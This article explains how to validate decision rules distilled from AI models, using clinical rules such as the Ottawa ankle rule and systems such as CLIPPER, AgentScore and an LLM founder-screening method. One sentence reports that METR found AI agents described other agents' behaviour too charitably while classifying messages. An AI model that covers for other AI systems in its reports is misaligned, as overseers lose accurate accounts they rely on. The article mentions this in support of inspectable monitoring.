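# Validating decision rules distilled from AI models before automated use

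## What a distilled decision rule is, and the stages medicine puts rules through

A decision rule is an explicit procedure that turns a few inputs into a recommended or executed action. For example, a bank might turn down every loan above five times the applicant's income, or a ward nurse might call a doctor whenever a temperature passes 39 degrees. People have long written such rules from experience or statistics, and AI models are now another source. A distilled decision rule is one that somebody extracted from an AI model, asked a model to write, or found with a search that a model guided. That model is called the source model. The finished rule runs without the source model, and a person can read the whole procedure in a minute or two. Because the rule can act on thousands of cases with nobody approving each one, it has to be tested before it is put into use.

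For about forty years, medicine has worked on how to test such rules, which its literature calls clinical decision rules or clinical prediction rules. *Methodologic Standards for the Development of Clinical Decision Rules in Emergency Medicine* (Stiell and Wells, 1999) defines one as a decision-making tool that comes from original research rather than expert consensus and combines three or more variables from a patient's history, examination or simple tests. A rule that a language model wrote from patient records and one that a statistician fitted by hand fit this definition equally well.

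### One rule in full

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that uses language models to help produce bedside scores. AgentScore produced the checklist below, which draws on the UK cystic fibrosis registry to identify patients at high risk of death from any cause. Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that damages the lungs. FEV1 is the volume of air a person can force out in one second, given here as a percentage of the volume expected for a healthy person of similar age and build.

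| Item | Points if true |
|---|---|
| FEV1 has declined by 15% or more from its best value in five years | 1 |
| FEV1 is now 50% or lower | 1 |
| FEV1 is now 30% or lower | 1 |
| Intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home | 1 |
| High risk | 2 or more in total |

Anyone can apply this rule by hand. A patient whose FEV1 is 30% or lower also meets the 50% item, so that one measurement is enough for the high-risk label. Everyone else needs two of the remaining three items. The wording doesn't specify whether a decline in FEV1 is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting value. A fall from 58% to 48% is ten percentage points but 17% of the starting value, so the patient's total is one or two depending on which the reader counts. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also label the outcome three-year mortality in the table's caption and one-year mortality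 in their text. A physician would settle such points by looking at the patient's history, but a program applies whichever reading its programmer chose.

### Four ways to get a rule out of a model

One way to distill a decision rule starts from a model that predicts well but that nobody can read, such as a large neural network. An engineer runs the model on many cases and fits a small, readable model to its outputs instead of to the real outcomes. The small model is often a decision tree, which *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) describes as a hierarchy of if-then rules in which each internal node tests a feature, each branch is a possible result, and each leaf gives an answer. It can also be a rule list, which checks conditions in order and gives the answer attached to the first one that holds. Because the engineer fits the tree to the model's outputs, the tree inherits the model's mistakes,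 and it adds its own where it is too small to reproduce those outputs. A rule's fidelity is the share of cases on which it agrees with the model.

Language models can also write the rule outright. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, built a system of this kind called CLIPPER, which works in rounds. In each round the software draws a sample of up to 100 labelled cases and asks a language model for one rule, in the form of a short Python function that returns yes or no. The software then runs the function on the whole training set, adds up the weight *p* of the positive cases it covers and the weight *q* of the negative ones, and gives the rule a vote of

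α = ½ ln((*p* + ε) / (*q* + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the fraction defined when *q* is zero. If a rule covers positives worth 30% of the total weight and negatives worth 5%, its vote is about 0.9. The software next lowers the weight of the positives that the rule covered and raises the weight of the negatives it covered by mistake, so that the following sample leans towards cases the rules so far explain badly. A new case counts as positive if the votes of the rules that cover it, plus a fixed default, add up to more than zero. Half a dozen to a dozen rules is a typical result, and they run as ordinary code.

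In tests on tabular data, CLIPPER improved slightly on older methods. With 1,200 training cases, its average error was 22.5%, against 23.4% for the same procedure when a conventional search wrote the rules from samples of the same size. Kumar and colleagues attribute the advantage to the language model's background knowledge. A rule produced this way therefore comes partly from what the model learned in training, not only from the derivation data. *From Prompts to Trees* relies on such knowledge even more openly. Its method first draws rules from the language model's prior knowledge, then arranges them into a tree using a few labelled examples.

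People already make rules this way for practical work. Kumar and colleagues mention that safety researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for classifying messages while investigating a hacking incident. The agents could have classified the messages directly, but METR had found that agents tended to describe other agents' behaviour too charitably, and a text pattern can at least be inspected.

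A model has less control over the result when it guides a search than when it writes the rule. The search covers an enormous number of possible checklists, since each can combine different variables and cut-offs. In AgentScore, a language model proposes items within a fixed grammar of thresholds, ranges, ratios, changes over time and short and/or combinations. Deterministic code then removes items that break the grammar, fail a statistical screen or duplicate other items, and assembles the final list using patient data. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues stress that the language model neither sets the score nor judges its clinical value. The distinction between guided search and rule-writing is not sharp, since CLIPPER's software also scores what the model writes and sometimes rejects it.

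Reinforcement learning instead produces a policy, which assigns an action to every situation. A program learns the policy by maximising a numerical reward over a sequence of decisions, either in a simulator or from records of past decisions. A policy for intensive care might choose a dose of fluid every few hours based on blood pressure and kidney function, with a reward if the patient survives. It becomes a decision rule when somebody writes it out as a table of situations and doses, or fits a small tree to its choices. Such a rule is harder to test than the cystic fibrosis checklist. Anyone can check the checklist's predictions against the registry's record of deaths, but hospital records show only what followed the dose the physician gave, not what would have followed another dose.

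### Assistive, directive and automated use

How much harm a wrong rule can do depends on who acts on it. *Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (Reilly and Evans, 2006) distinguishes prediction rules from decision rules. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) explains that an assistive prediction rule gives clinicians a probability and leaves the course of action to them, while a directive decision rule names the next test or treatment. In automated use, the output triggers the action itself. The cystic fibrosis checklist could put the words "high risk" on a chart, advise the physician to refer the patient to a transplant centre, or feed software that books the referral for patients with two points and does nothing for patients with one.

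The Ottawa ankle rule is a checklist that emergency physicians use to decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray, and a trial of it gives evidence of what physicians' own judgment adds to a rule. Stiell, Wells and colleagues (1995), in *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography*, taught the rule to more than 200 physicians in eight Canadian hospitals and left every decision to the physician on duty. Physicians saw 1,090 important fractures in the following year. In six of these patients, they had read the rule as negative but ordered an X-ray anyway, mostly because the ankle was grossly swollen, which is not on the checklist. Software that cancelled the X-ray after every negative reading would have missed all six fractures.

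Schwab (2006), however, argues in *Improving Clinical Decision Making by Excising the Physician's Judgment* that removing the physician's judgement can improve decisions, and the Ottawa trial offers some support for this view. Seven patients who went home without an X-ray turned out to have a fracture, and in six of those cases the physician had either not used the rule or misapplied it. Physicians also found six fractures for reasons outside the rule. These numbers are too small to show whether judgement or lapses from the rule had the larger effect. They do suggest that automating the rule would catch fractures missed because a busy physician forgot it, but would miss the six that physicians found for other reasons. Automation also wouldn't correct careless examinations, and one of the two most common errors in the trial was failing to press along the whole lower rear edge of the outer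 ankle bone.

A physician also knows when not to apply the rule. Stiell and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable in patients who are drunk or confused, have other painful injuries or reduced sensation, or do not share a language with the examiner. These exclusions are not among the rule's items, so for automated use somebody has to turn each one into an input and make sure that the data contain it.

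When medicine lets a step run without a physician, a false alarm can do little harm. *Clinical decision rules in primary care* (Heerink, Oudega and colleagues, 2023) describes a pathway for suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, in which a raised result on a blood test called D-dimer leads straight to an ultrasound scan without the general practitioner stepping in. A false alarm at that step leads to an unnecessary scan. Automatically withholding a scan would be more serious, because a clot could be missed.

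### The stages, and what each level of evidence permits

Wasson and colleagues set out standards for building clinical rules in 1985, and later authors extended them to cover what should happen after a rule is built. Stiell and Wells divide the process into six questions, starting with whether the rule is needed. They look for a demonstrated inefficiency or variation in current practice, and they warn against rules that only reflect the analysis of a convenient dataset. Some rules are developed without this check. Heerink and colleagues cite the STONE score, whose critics could not see what part it would play in actual decisions and found that it did no better than clinical judgement. Asking whether a rule is needed matters more now that a language model can produce a plausible checklist from a spreadsheet in an afternoon.

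Next, researchers derive the rule by recording possible predictors and the outcome in a group of patients, the derivation cohort, and building the rule from them. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* lists the usual requirements, including that whoever records the predictors must not know the outcome and whoever judges the outcome must not know the predictors. In narrow validation, researchers apply the finished rule to new patients who resemble the derivation cohort, and in broad validation they apply it to varied patients, clinicians and places. Impact analysis then tests whether care improves when clinicians use the rule, first in one setting and then in several. Stiell and Wells's final stages are assessing cost-effectiveness and actively spreading the rule, since publication alone rarely changes practice.

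Reilly and Evans divided the middle of this sequence into five levels of evidence and stated what clinicians may do at each. The table follows the version in Cowley and colleagues.

| Level | Evidence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derivation only | No use in patient care before further testing |
| 2 | Narrow validation: a prospective test in one setting | Cautious use in patients similar to the derivation cohort |
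| 3 | Broad validation: tests in varied settings, with a wide spectrum of patients and clinicians | Confidence that the predictions are accurate |
| 4 | Narrow impact analysis: clinicians in one setting decided better with the rule | Cautious use to inform decisions in similar settings |
| 5 | Broad impact analysis: the same result in varied settings | Use in varied settings, with confidence that patients benefit |

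The step from level 3 to level 4 is the easiest to overlook. A level 3 rule predicts well, but it is still unclear whether anyone should act on it, because physicians may already know what it predicts, may ignore it, or may respond to a correct prediction with the wrong treatment. Reilly and Evans write that very few rules have had a formal impact analysis, and that without one clinicians cannot know whether using a rule will help or harm.

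Cowley and colleagues allow one arguable exception at the bottom of the scale, for the rare rule intended for a single setting only. The exception addresses differences between places, but a single setting also changes from year to year, so developers who distil a rule from one company's records may be wrong to rely on it.

All five levels of the scale are for rules used by clinicians, and none is for automated use. Even at level 5, the evidence comes from physicians who use the rule but are free to overrule it, so it doesn't directly show how the rule would perform alone.

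Some of the medical literature numbers the levels in the opposite order. In the scheme of McGinn, Guyatt and colleagues (2000), in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, level 1 rules are the best, having been validated in a new clinical setting, and are the most appropriate for use. *Systematic review of risk assessment tools for post-discharge mortality among children* describes a four-level hierarchy in the same order, from level 4 for rules that have only been derived to level 1 for rules with an impact analysis. "Level 1" can therefore describe a rule that is ready for clinical use or one that is not, depending on the scale.

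### The Ottawa ankle rule, stage by stage

Few rules have gone through every stage, and the Ottawa ankle rule is the standard example of one that has. *A study to develop clinical decision rules*, the University of Ottawa thesis behind the rule, first examined the need for a rule by reviewing practice at two large university hospitals, where most patients with ankle injuries were X-rayed but few of the X-rays showed a fracture. According to Cowley and colleagues, most physicians thought a fracture highly unlikely but still ordered many of these X-rays because they lacked a safe reason to skip them.

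For the derivation, published as *A study to develop clinical decision rules for the use of radiography* (1992), emergency physicians recorded 32 clinical variables for 750 adults before any X-ray. The researchers checked how reliably physicians could assess each variable, then used regression and repeated splitting of patients into subgroups to find the combination that best separated broken ankles from sprained ones. The rule called for an ankle X-ray if the patient had pain near the malleoli, the bony knobs on either side of the ankle, and at least one of three conditions: age 55 or over, bone tenderness at the rear edge or tip of either malleolus, or inability to bear weight both right after the injury and in the emergency department. A second rule covered midfoot fractures.

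The patients in the study had 689 ankle X-ray series, which showed 70 significant fractures. The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the full counts.

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule positive (X-ray) | 70 | 371 | 441 |
| Rule negative (no X-ray) | 0 | 248 | 248 |
| Total | 70 | 619 | 689 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition that a rule catches, here 70 of 70, or 100%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that it clears, here 248 of 619, or 40.1%. Those 248 patients are 36.0% of everyone who had an ankle X-ray, which is the expected reduction in X-rays from using the rule. Only 70 of the 441 patients with a positive result had a fracture, a positive predictive value of 16%. This matters little for a rule meant to rule out fractures, because a false alarm leads only to an X-ray that the patient would have had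 anyway.

AUROC, the most common single measure of accuracy in studies of AI models, is the chance that a rule scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For a rule with only two outputs, AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the Ottawa rule's AUROC on these data is 0.70. Many published risk models have a higher AUROC, but most of them could not safely be used to send anyone home. AUROC averages over every possible cut-off, while a rule in use has only one. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the cystic fibrosis checklist required three points instead of two, it would flag fewer patients who go on to live and miss more who go on to die. Rules that output a probability also need a calibration check, for example whether about 20 in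 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the condition.

Narrow validation came a year later. In *Decision rules for the use of radiography in acute ankle injuries* (1993), again at two university hospitals, physicians applied the original rules to 1,032 patients. The ankle rule detected all 121 ankle fractures, and the foot rule detected 98% of 49 midfoot fractures. The researchers then used these patients to refine the rules, so they had to test the refined versions on new patients. Among 453 further patients, the refined rules detected all 50 ankle fractures, with an estimated 34% reduction in ankle X-rays. The 95% confidence interval for detecting ankle fractures runs from 93% to 100%, so this result alone could not exclude a rule that misses one fracture in fourteen. The first stage also showed a weakness in the inputs, because physicians did not always agree when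 they applied the ankle rule. In 116 patients, their agreement beyond chance was 0.56 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Impact analysis of the rules began at one hospital. *Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) compared 2,342 adults seen before and after physicians at a university hospital adopted the rules, with a community hospital as control. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the university hospital and rose by 2% at the control hospital. The rules again identified all 74 ankle fractures. Patients who left without an X-ray spent 80 minutes in the department, compared with 116 for patients who were X-rayed and had no fracture. The study was not randomised, but a general decline in X-ray use is unlikely to explain the fall, because there was none at the control hospital.

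The trial by Stiell and colleagues, of 12,777 adults in eight hospitals, provided the broad impact analysis. The share of patients who had an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% in the year before the rule to 60.9% in the year with it, a relative fall of 26.4%, with a fall at every hospital. Among patients who were followed up, 0.5% of those without an X-ray had a fracture that was found later, compared with 0.4% of those with one, and all of these fractures healed without lasting effects. The trial had no concurrent control group, and nobody had counted missed fractures in the earlier year, so it cannot show directly that the rule missed no more fractures than the old practice did. A randomised trial of 4,129 patients in five Paris teaching hospitals later compared teaching the rule with no teaching. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies* reports that physicians in the taught group used the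 rule for 93% of patients.

The reduction in X-rays shrank from a potential 36% at derivation to 34% at validation, 28% in the first hospital that used the rule and 26% across eight hospitals. Part of this decline came from physicians' caution. In 4.9% of cases in the eight-hospital trial, they ordered an X-ray that the rule did not call for, and they found six fractures on these extra X-rays. Fully automated use of the rule would have avoided more X-rays but missed more fractures.

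Much of the broad validation came after these trials, so the rule did not go through the levels in strict order. Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues (2003), in *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle*, pooled 27 studies with 15,581 patients, 47 of whom had a fracture despite a negative result. By then the rule no longer included age and used only tenderness at fixed spots and the ability to walk four steps. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 96.4% to 99.6% across groups of studies. Specificity in single studies ranged from 10% to 79%, so the rule would have spared most patients without a fracture an X-ray in some hospitals, but few in others.

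A newer review, *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures* (Gomes, Chau and colleagues, 2022), is less reassuring. It combined 15 studies of 8,560 adults in 13 countries and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 25%, with sensitivity as low as 59% in single studies. The low average sensitivity comes mostly from two studies, one from Amsterdam and one from Turkey, which account for 113 of the 130 missed fractures. Twelve of the sixteen sets of results show a sensitivity of 96% or more. Excluding the two studies would still be a mistake, since a hospital adopting the rule cannot know beforehand which group it will resemble.

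The written rule is the same everywhere, so the differences must come from the patients, the people examining them or how each study was run. Bachmann and colleagues suspect differences in clinical skill and experience. They also point out that patients differ in how readily they show pain, which would raise false alarms in some populations and missed fractures in others. Tenderness is an input that the examiner has to elicit from the patient. An automated rule takes its inputs from a form, a sensor or a database field, and a study validating it has to cover how those values get there as well as the calculation that uses them.

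## Derivation studies: what the data used to build a rule can show

Researchers who derive a rule can measure how well it fits the cases they built it from and, if they work carefully, estimate how well it would do on further cases from the same source. Readers need that estimate more than the fit, but it can be wrong in several new ways when a language model proposes the rules.

### What a sound derivation needs

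The cases should resemble the people the rule is for. Cowley and colleagues prefer studies that follow patients forward, ideally in several centres, over studies of old records, because researchers can then measure and document each predictor properly. They advise against most case-control studies, in which researchers choose one group with the condition and another without it. This choice fixes the share of positive cases, so the data cannot show how likely the condition is for a patient with a given score.

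Even a large dataset can leave out the kinds of people a rule will be used to assess. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) compiled the careers of 9,000 start-up founders, mostly American, for comparing ways of predicting which founders succeed. Founders count as successful if their company was sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than that sum. They count as unsuccessful if their company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and had no sale, listing or substantial further funding within eight years. Founders who never raised any money fit neither definition, but an investment firm that used a rule from these data to screen all its applicants would encounter many of them. The data also contain a higher proportion of successes than the market does (9% against 1.9%), and Chen and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating from one to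 the other.

Existing records rarely allow blind assessment of the outcome. One AgentScore checklist predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, partly from a high level of creatinine in the blood. The outcome is a diagnosis code in the hospital record, and physicians base that diagnosis on a rise in creatinine, so the checklist partly predicts a diagnosis from the test used to make it. The founder data have a similar problem, because investors who put $500 million into a company usually know whether its founder has sold a company before. A rule that favours such founders may be predicting investors' preferences as much as the company's prospects.

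A derivation also needs enough cases with the outcome. Cowley and colleagues set a minimum of ten outcome events per predictor, since with few events and many variables some variable will match the outcome by luck. The Ottawa ankle study fell well short, with 70 fractures for 32 recorded variables. Its rule still caught every ankle fracture among the next 1,032 patients, so a shortfall is a reason to doubt a rule but doesn't prove it is bad. When a language model writes the rules, the number of predictors is uncertain, because nobody can count the patterns the model could have written down in place of the thirty it did.

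### Optimism and the bootstrap

A rule scores better on its derivation data than on fresh cases, because the builder chose its items and cut-offs partly to fit chance patterns in those data. This gap is called optimism. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (TRIPOD), a reporting standard, lists two causes: too few outcome events for the number of candidate predictors, and selection among those predictors. It recommends that every study developing a model include internal validation.

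The simplest form of internal validation is to set aside a random part of the data for testing. *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, a review, covered 34 articles. Sixteen included a development study with internal validation, and 11 of those had split the sample. The reviewers call this approach weak and inefficient. It leaves less data for building the rule, and the result depends on which patients end up in the test part. Cross-validation uses every patient for both building and testing. Researchers divide the data into, say, five parts called folds, build the rule on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test once.

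The reviewers' own preference is bootstrapping, because it can account for optimism from the whole building process. *Protocol for the derivation and validation of a clinical prediction model*, the plan for a study of childhood asthma, sets out the procedure:

1. Build the rule on all the patients and record its AUROC on them, which is the apparent score.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size at random from the same patients, returning each one to the pool after drawing. Some patients appear more than once, and on average about 37% do not appear at all.
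3. Build a rule from the new sample by the same procedure, including the choice of variables.
4. Score that rule on the new sample and on the original patients. The difference is one estimate of optimism.
5. Repeat up to 500 times, average the differences, and subtract the average from the apparent score.

In symbols, with *B* resamples,

corrected AUROC = apparent AUROC − (1/*B*) Σ (AUROC of rule *b* on resample *b* − AUROC of rule *b* on the original patients).

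Suppose a rule has an apparent AUROC of 0.80, and the rules built from resamples average 0.82 on their own resamples and 0.76 on the original patients. The optimism is the difference, 0.06, and subtracting it from 0.80 gives a corrected AUROC of 0.74. The method works because a resample differs from the original sample in roughly the way that the original sample differs from the population it came from. Researchers can therefore use the original sample in place of the population to measure how much the rules overfit.

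All of this depends on the third step. Suppose researchers use all the patients to pick six variables out of sixty, then recalculate only the weights in each resample. The six variables already suit the full data, so the estimate leaves out the optimism that came from choosing them.

The corrected score also applies only to the source of the data. *Empirically Derived Dehydration Scoring and Decision Tree Models for Children With Diarrhea* used 1,000 resamples to correct the measured performance of a dehydration score and a decision tree built at a site in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The article presents the correction as the drop to expect in a new population. That is too strong a claim, because every resample is drawn from the same Dhaka children, examined in the same study.

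When a language model writes the rules, repeating every step means calling the model again for each resample, which is affordable. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues put the model fees for one AgentScore run at about $1.12, and their runs took 50 minutes on average. Five hundred resamples would cost about $560 and take 17 days on a single machine, while five-fold cross-validation would take an afternoon.

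### The founder-screening system

Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, built a rule-writing system using data on 4,500 VCBench founders, about 405 of them successful. The system gives the language model GPT-5.2 a prompt with the profiles of 60 successful and 60 unsuccessful founders and has it write 30 rules. Each rule is a line of Python that returns true or false. One rule checks whether a founder attended a university in the world's top 50 and has already sold a company or taken one public.

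The software then runs each rule on all 4,500 founders and keeps the rules that meet three conditions. A rule's lift, which is the success rate among the founders it matches divided by the overall success rate, must be above 1. Its p-value on a one-sided binomial test must be below 0.05, meaning that a rule with no real connection to success would do at least this well less than 5% of the time. It must also match between 1% and 50% of founders. A logistic regression then gives each remaining rule a weight.

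In a second round, the software groups founders by the rules they match, finds groups in which the rules fail to separate successes from failures, and looks for successful founders whom the best rules do not cover. It gives the model examples of both and prompts it for 30 more rules. Nineteen of the 30 rules from the first round reached significance, as did 21 of the 30 from the second.

If all 30 rules were worthless, each would have a 5% chance of passing, so the expected number of passes would be 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. The chance of at least one pass, if the rules are independent, would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over two rounds of 30, those figures rise to three passes and 95%. Nineteen rules passed, far more than 1.5, so most of the rules reflect real patterns in these data. A stricter filter could use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of rules tested and so requires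 a p-value below 0.0017 for 30 rules. Several of the published rules have p-values below 0.001 and would pass this filter too.

The arithmetic assumes, however, that whoever wrote the rules had not seen the founders used to test them. The first prompt contained 60 of the 405 successes, about one in seven. A rule that matches 45 founders, the minimum allowed, and has no real connection to success would match about four successes at the 9% base rate. It needs eight to pass, and the model could supply the other four by shaping the rule around successful founders it saw in the prompt.

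Narrow rules are the most exposed to this, and the second round produced many. The median significant rule matched 3.0% of founders, down from 11.0%. Readers can recover the counts behind the strongest rules from the published percentages.

| Rule | Round | Founders matched | Successful | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has sold or listed a company before | 1 | 142 | 39 | 3.05 |
| Security industry and a technical security job | 2 | 17 | 10 | 6.54 |
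| Has taken a company public | 2 | 21 | 9 | 4.76 |
| Has sold or listed two or more companies | 2 | 28 | 11 | 4.37 |
| Board or advisory role and a previous sale or listing | 2 | 40 | 13 | 3.61 |

All four second-round rules in the table match fewer than 1% of founders, which is below the system's own minimum, so the software should have discarded them. Ten successes among 17 founders is too many to be pure luck, but the sample is too small to show much about the size of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 36% to 78%, and it doesn't account for this rule having ranked first in a list of 30.

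Mahesh and colleagues accept a 5% false positive rate when filtering rules because the rules go through cross-validation afterwards. Cross-validation cannot justify that rate, because the filter has already used all 4,500 founders and only the regression weights are learned inside the folds. This is data leakage, since the test cases helped select the rules being tested.

The worthless rule matches 45 founders, eight of them successful, so each of the five folds holds about nine of these founders and one or two of the successes. The rule's success rate is about 18% in the four training folds, so the regression gives it a positive weight. The rate in the test fold also averages about 18%, twice the base rate, because the filter kept the rule for its lucky successes across the whole dataset. The rule therefore passes cross-validation, although its success rate among new founders would be 9%.

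Moving the prompt, the filter and the second round inside the folds would fix this, because the model and the filter would then never use the founders held out for testing. It would have added very little expense, since the system calls the model once per round, and two rounds in each of five folds make ten calls. The finished rules could also be tested on other founders from VCBench, which has 9,000 profiles, twice as many as Mahesh and colleagues used.

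The size of the leak in the published results is unknown, and they are hard to read for another reason. The system's first round had a positive predictive value of 30.6% and a sensitivity of 21.0%. The second had 37.5% and 16.3%. Mahesh and colleagues combine the two measures into a score called F0.5, which gives more weight to positive predictive value:

F0.5 = 1.25 × PPV × sensitivity / (0.25 × PPV + sensitivity).

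Mahesh and colleagues report that F0.5 fell from 27.7% to 25.0% in the second round. But the precision and sensitivity they report for that round give an F0.5 of 29.8%, and sensitivity would have to be about 11% to give 25.0%. Averaging over folds could explain a small discrepancy, but probably not one of five points, so it is unclear whether the second round helped. They also write that their system outperforms GPT-4o, which judged the founders directly and scored 25.7%, although their reported score of 25.0% is lower. Their score is also optimistic because they selected rules using these founders' outcomes, whereas GPT-4o was not fitted to those outcomes.

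Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did the same kind of work more safely in *RLIE*. In each round, a language model sees 20 training examples and writes five rules in plain English, such as one that favours headlines with a surprising outcome. Software drops rules that apply to less than a fifth of the training cases and fits a regression on the remaining rules. In the next round, the model sees the cases that the regression got most wrong. The software uses a separate validation set to choose which ten rules to keep and when to stop. Because it picks the best of up to 20 rounds on that set, the validation score is biased upward too, and Yang and colleagues report accuracy on a third set not used to build the rules.

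On those test cases, the rules identified AI-written text with 90.7% accuracy. Accuracy was 63.1% when the model wrote rules from the task description alone and the validation set was used only to pick the best one. Unlike the founder rules, these rules cannot run alone, because a language model must decide whether each one applies to a given text.

### AgentScore

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested AgentScore on eight tasks from two American databases of hospital records, such as predicting death in hospital among patients with heart failure. They used five-fold cross-validation for each task, repeating the entire rule construction in every fold. They used about 64% of the cases to build the rules, 16% to choose among them, and the remaining 20% only for the final test.

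The language model receives variable names and summary statistics, but no patient records, and proposes a small batch of checklist items in each of up to 100 rounds. Code keeps an item only if it has an AUROC of at least 0.60 on its own and doesn't flag almost the same positive patients as an item already kept. A separate call to the model can then reject an item as clinically implausible, but cannot add or change one. Finally, the model suggests a checklist of at most six items and revises it over ten steps as scores come back, while code keeps the best version and sets the cut-off.

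The 0.60 floor protects against multiple testing much better than a p-value of 0.05 does. The smallest of the eight tasks has 8,245 cases, so about 1,300 are available for choosing among items. A worthless item that flags half of them would have an expected AUROC of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.014. Reaching 0.60 by chance would take a deviation of seven standard deviations, which will not happen even in a few million proposals. However, the floor also removes rare but reliable warning signs. An item that is true of 15% of the patients who die and of none who live has an AUROC of 0.575, so AgentScore would discard it.

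The next table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged over the eight tasks.

| Method | What it produces | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Up to four levels of if-then splits | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum of all variables | 0.72 |
| AutoScore | Points out of 100 | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | Checklist, one point per item | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | Short score | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | Short score | 0.66 |
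| Optimal Checklists | Checklist, one point per item | 0.62 |
| Language model alone | Checklist without the data tests | 0.59 |

The bottom row matters most to anyone who asks a chatbot for a checklist. Without the tests and feedback from data, the same language model produced checklists not much better than guessing. The data tests also seem to matter more than the choice of model, because results changed little when Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o or the open model DeepSeek V3.2.

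AgentScore has a modest lead over the other short scores. It had the highest AUROC among them in three of the eight tasks, and it leads on average because it rarely does badly. The comparison restricted FasterRisk and RiskSLIM to weights of −1, 0 and 1, although both can use larger ones, and the statistical tests counted some failed runs of the competing methods as an AUROC of 0.50. Giving FasterRisk the items that AgentScore had found raised its AUROC from 0.68 to 0.69, so the language model's items account for only part of the lead.

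AgentScore goes against two pieces of advice from Cowley and colleagues by screening predictors one at a time and adding up those it keeps with equal weights. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues defend the equal weights by citing research from 1979 in which equally weighted sums often did about as well as sums with fitted weights. Their own results support this choice, since logistic regression with fitted weights and access to every variable scored only 0.01 higher.

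AgentScore's default cut-off is harder to defend, because it maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. This criterion would rank a rule with 80% sensitivity and 65% specificity above the original Ottawa ankle rule, with 100% and 40%, although the first rule would miss one fracture in five. A rule meant to send people home needs a different criterion, which AgentScore allows.

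Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also ran two tests on outside cohorts. In the first, they built checklists to predict death in intensive care at one hospital and applied them at another, where the AUROC averaged 0.738. This was higher than the AUROCs of SOFA and SAPS-I, two long-established intensive care scores, but lower than the 0.759 of Optimal Checklists, the weakest of the trained methods in the table.

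The other test applied checklists built on the UK cystic fibrosis registry to the Canadian one. AgentScore again beat the existing guidelines, and Optimal Checklists fell to an AUROC of 0.454, which is worse than guessing. But AgentScore's complete checklists reached an AUROC of only 0.601, about the minimum required of a single item. Differences in the outcome may explain part of this weakness. Deaths make up 4.9% of the UK cases and 32.0% of the Canadian ones, which suggests that the two datasets count deaths over different periods.

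A survey of 18 clinicians in six countries examined whether physicians like the form of these checklists. Each clinician compared four AgentScore checklists with matching FasterRisk scores. They didn't know which method had produced which, and were told to assume that both predicted equally well. They judged the AgentScore version closer to the reasoning in clinical guidelines in 85% of the comparisons and easier to use at the bedside in 71%, and they would rather deploy it in 81%. For overall preference, 12 clinicians chose AgentScore, one chose FasterRisk and five chose neither.

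The percentages come from 72 comparisons made by only 18 people, but the significance tests treated the comparisons as independent. The instructions excluded accuracy from the comparisons, so the answers are evidence only about layout and wording. The clinicians' replies on trust are more relevant to validation. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust in an AI-generated score at 2.72 on average, and at 4.39 if it had been externally validated on 50,000 patients. No AgentScore checklist has had external validation on that scale. The Canadian registry contains 7,582 patients, and the two hospitals in the intensive care test had 8,000 stays in total.

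### Leaks that a held-out test can miss

Keeping test cases out of the construction removes the leak in the founder system, but information can also leak when the same patient appears in both the building data and the test data. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues write in their main text that they held out 20% of patients, but in their appendix that they divided the data by hospital admission or intensive care stay. If the appendix is right, a patient with three admissions could have two in the building data and one in the test data. The effect is probably small here because a six-item checklist is too simple to encode individual patients, but it could be serious in a large neural network.

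Timing matters more for the kidney checklist. According to the appendix, most of the MIMIC tasks, including this one, could use laboratory results from up to 245 hours after admission, a little over ten days. The figure may be a misprint for 24, since the same appendix gives 24 hours for predicting length of stay. If it is correct, many of the creatinine results date from after the injury began, and the checklist detects kidney injury more than it predicts it. Cross-validation would not reveal this, because the test folds also contain the late results. Kumar and colleagues dealt with the same problem when they tested CLIPPER on a bank's marketing records. They removed the length of the sales call from the variables, because it is unknown until the call ends.

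Developers can also leak information through their own choices. Mahesh and colleagues chose 120 profiles per prompt because only 30% of rules passed the coverage test with 50. They chose 30 rules per round because asking for 50 lowered the pass rate from 63% to 40%. They measured those pass rates on the founder data, so the settings suit these founders a little better than they would suit others. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by choosing CLIPPER's prompts, tools and other settings on ten separate datasets. They then reported results on eight datasets they had not used in the design, with a quarter of the cases in each held out.

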